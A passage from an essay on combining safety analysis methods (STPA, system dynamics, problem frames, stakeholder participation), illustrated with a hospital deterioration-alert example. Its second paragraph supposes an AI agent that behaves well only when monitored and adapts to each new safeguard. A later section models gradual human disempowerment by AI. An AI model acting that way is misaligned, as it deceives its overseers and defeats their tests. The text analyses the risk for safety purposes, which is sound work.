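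STPA can account for this if analysts include drivers in the control structure and ask how they will respond. The analysts might then test the brakes with real drivers. Rasmussen advises making the limit of safe operation visible and letting people learn to cope near it, because they may use up any extra safety margin.

Such tests are less reliable if the person or system being controlled can learn how they work. An AI agent that behaved well only when monitored could give its overseers accurate feedback about its monitored work but a false impression of the rest. Analysts who use STPA for security consider deliberate opponents, but the agent might adapt to each new safeguard. They would then have to repeat the analysis and use tests that the agent could not distinguish from ordinary work.

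### Simulations that fit the past

System dynamics can represent drift and adaptation, but a simulation may match every past record and still give the wrong forecast. Suppose the hospital has used its alert for years, and the ward team has treated everyone in the high-risk group early. The records show that 10% deteriorate each quarter. Two models could explain this:

| | Risk without treatment | Reduction from treatment | Recorded rate | Forecast if alerts stop |
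|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 30 percentage points | 10% | 40% |
| Model B | 15% | 5 percentage points | 10% | 15% |

Both models fit the records exactly, and another ten years of the same data would not help the hospital choose between them. Under Model B, the group falls below the alert threshold, while under Model A, stopping the alerts would be dangerous. To distinguish them, the hospital needs evidence about comparable patients who did not receive early treatment.

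Modellers often deal with uncertain settings by varying them. In the NASA study described earlier, the researchers varied the settings for the new safety authority by up to 30%. If the hospital did the same with Model A's estimate of the benefit of treatment, it would try values from 21 to 39 percentage points and never reach Model B's estimate of 5. Varying the numbers would not reveal a missing feedback loop either.

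The same problem affects the argument about gradual disempowerment. Suppose AI removes 5% of people's influence each year, and resistance restores either 4% or 1%. After 50 years, the share of influence that remains is:

Strong resistance: 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

Weak resistance: 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 0.13

Nobody has a measure of influence that would show which figure is more accurate. Selbst and colleagues warn that, without enough information, "approximations are as likely to make things worse as better". They advise studying a technology's possible effects before introducing it, and strongly resisting it if the system is too complex to model.

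A simulation can still show which missing number matters most, which for the hospital is the untreated risk.

### Assumptions about a changing world

Problem frames let analysts write down and check an assumption such as W-1, but the assumption has to stay true long enough to be useful. Jedlička mentions the example of a bank run. If customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and cause it to fail. A program that relied on steady withdrawals and published a warning when they rose could help make its own assumption false.

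Analysts can catch this with the earlier section's test of whether an assumption would still hold with the software in use, if they foresee how customers would react. But they may lack the local knowledge to do so. Selbst and colleagues describe light bulbs and generators that engineers in France developed for West Africa. These failed there partly because the engineers had not considered how villages might share generators, or how people measured and paid for electricity.

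Regular checks, like those for leading indicators, work for observable facts, such as how many households share a generator. They work less well for a requirement such as "treat applicants fairly", because court cases, legislation and public debate can change what counts as fair. The software could then correctly implement a requirement that people no longer accept.

### Participation and power

The people affected may notice such changes before the developers do, which is a good reason to involve them in building the model. But involvement does not give them the power to act on what the model shows. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI, a Dutch government fraud-detection system, and the legislation behind it were unlawful because they violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Participants in a modelling workshop could have raised the same objections, but the government could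 have ignored them. In STPA's terms, they would have provided feedback without having a control action like the court's.

The timing of participation matters too. Selbst and colleagues argue that developers who start from a technology and work outwards never get a chance to ask whether to build it. If a hospital involves patients only after buying an alert system, they can suggest a different threshold but may be unable to refuse the system.

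Advocates of community-based system dynamics have a partial answer, since people who can build their own model may use it to persuade a court, a council or the press. Dobbe goes further and says vulnerable people should have a say in designing the control structure. For the hospital, this could mean giving a patients' representative a vote on the safety committee or the authority to suspend the alert. The hospital's managers would have to agree to give up some of their power.

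### Combining the methods

The case for combining the methods is that each can supply information another needs. Analysts can use STPA to identify who can act, problem frames to check those people's assumptions, and system dynamics to work out how soon their actions will take effect. Outsiders can point out losses and causes the analysts missed. The NASA study shows that at least two of the methods can work together, since researchers used its simulation to rank many of the risks from their STAMP analysis.

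Every additional method takes time and expertise, and different analysts may draw the control structure differently. A mistake can also pass from one method to the next. If the simulation uses the same incomplete diagram as the STPA, agreement between them is not independent evidence that either is right. A sensible compromise is to start with STPA and add another method when a loss scenario depends on a doubtful assumption, a delay or a disputed cause.

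In the hospital, this combination would expose the false assumption about outcome records, show the alerts switching on and off, and add the nurses' observation that patients without alerts have fewer checks. STPA would then help assign the repairs to the data team, the ward and the safety committee. But if insurers sent patients to whichever hospital charged least, and every hospital cut its night staff to compete, the repaired alert would reach wards where nobody was free to respond. The committee could record the danger but could not make insurers pay more or stop rival hospitals from cutting staff. Patients would also still disagree about how many unnecessary treatments are worth accepting to prevent one missed emergency.
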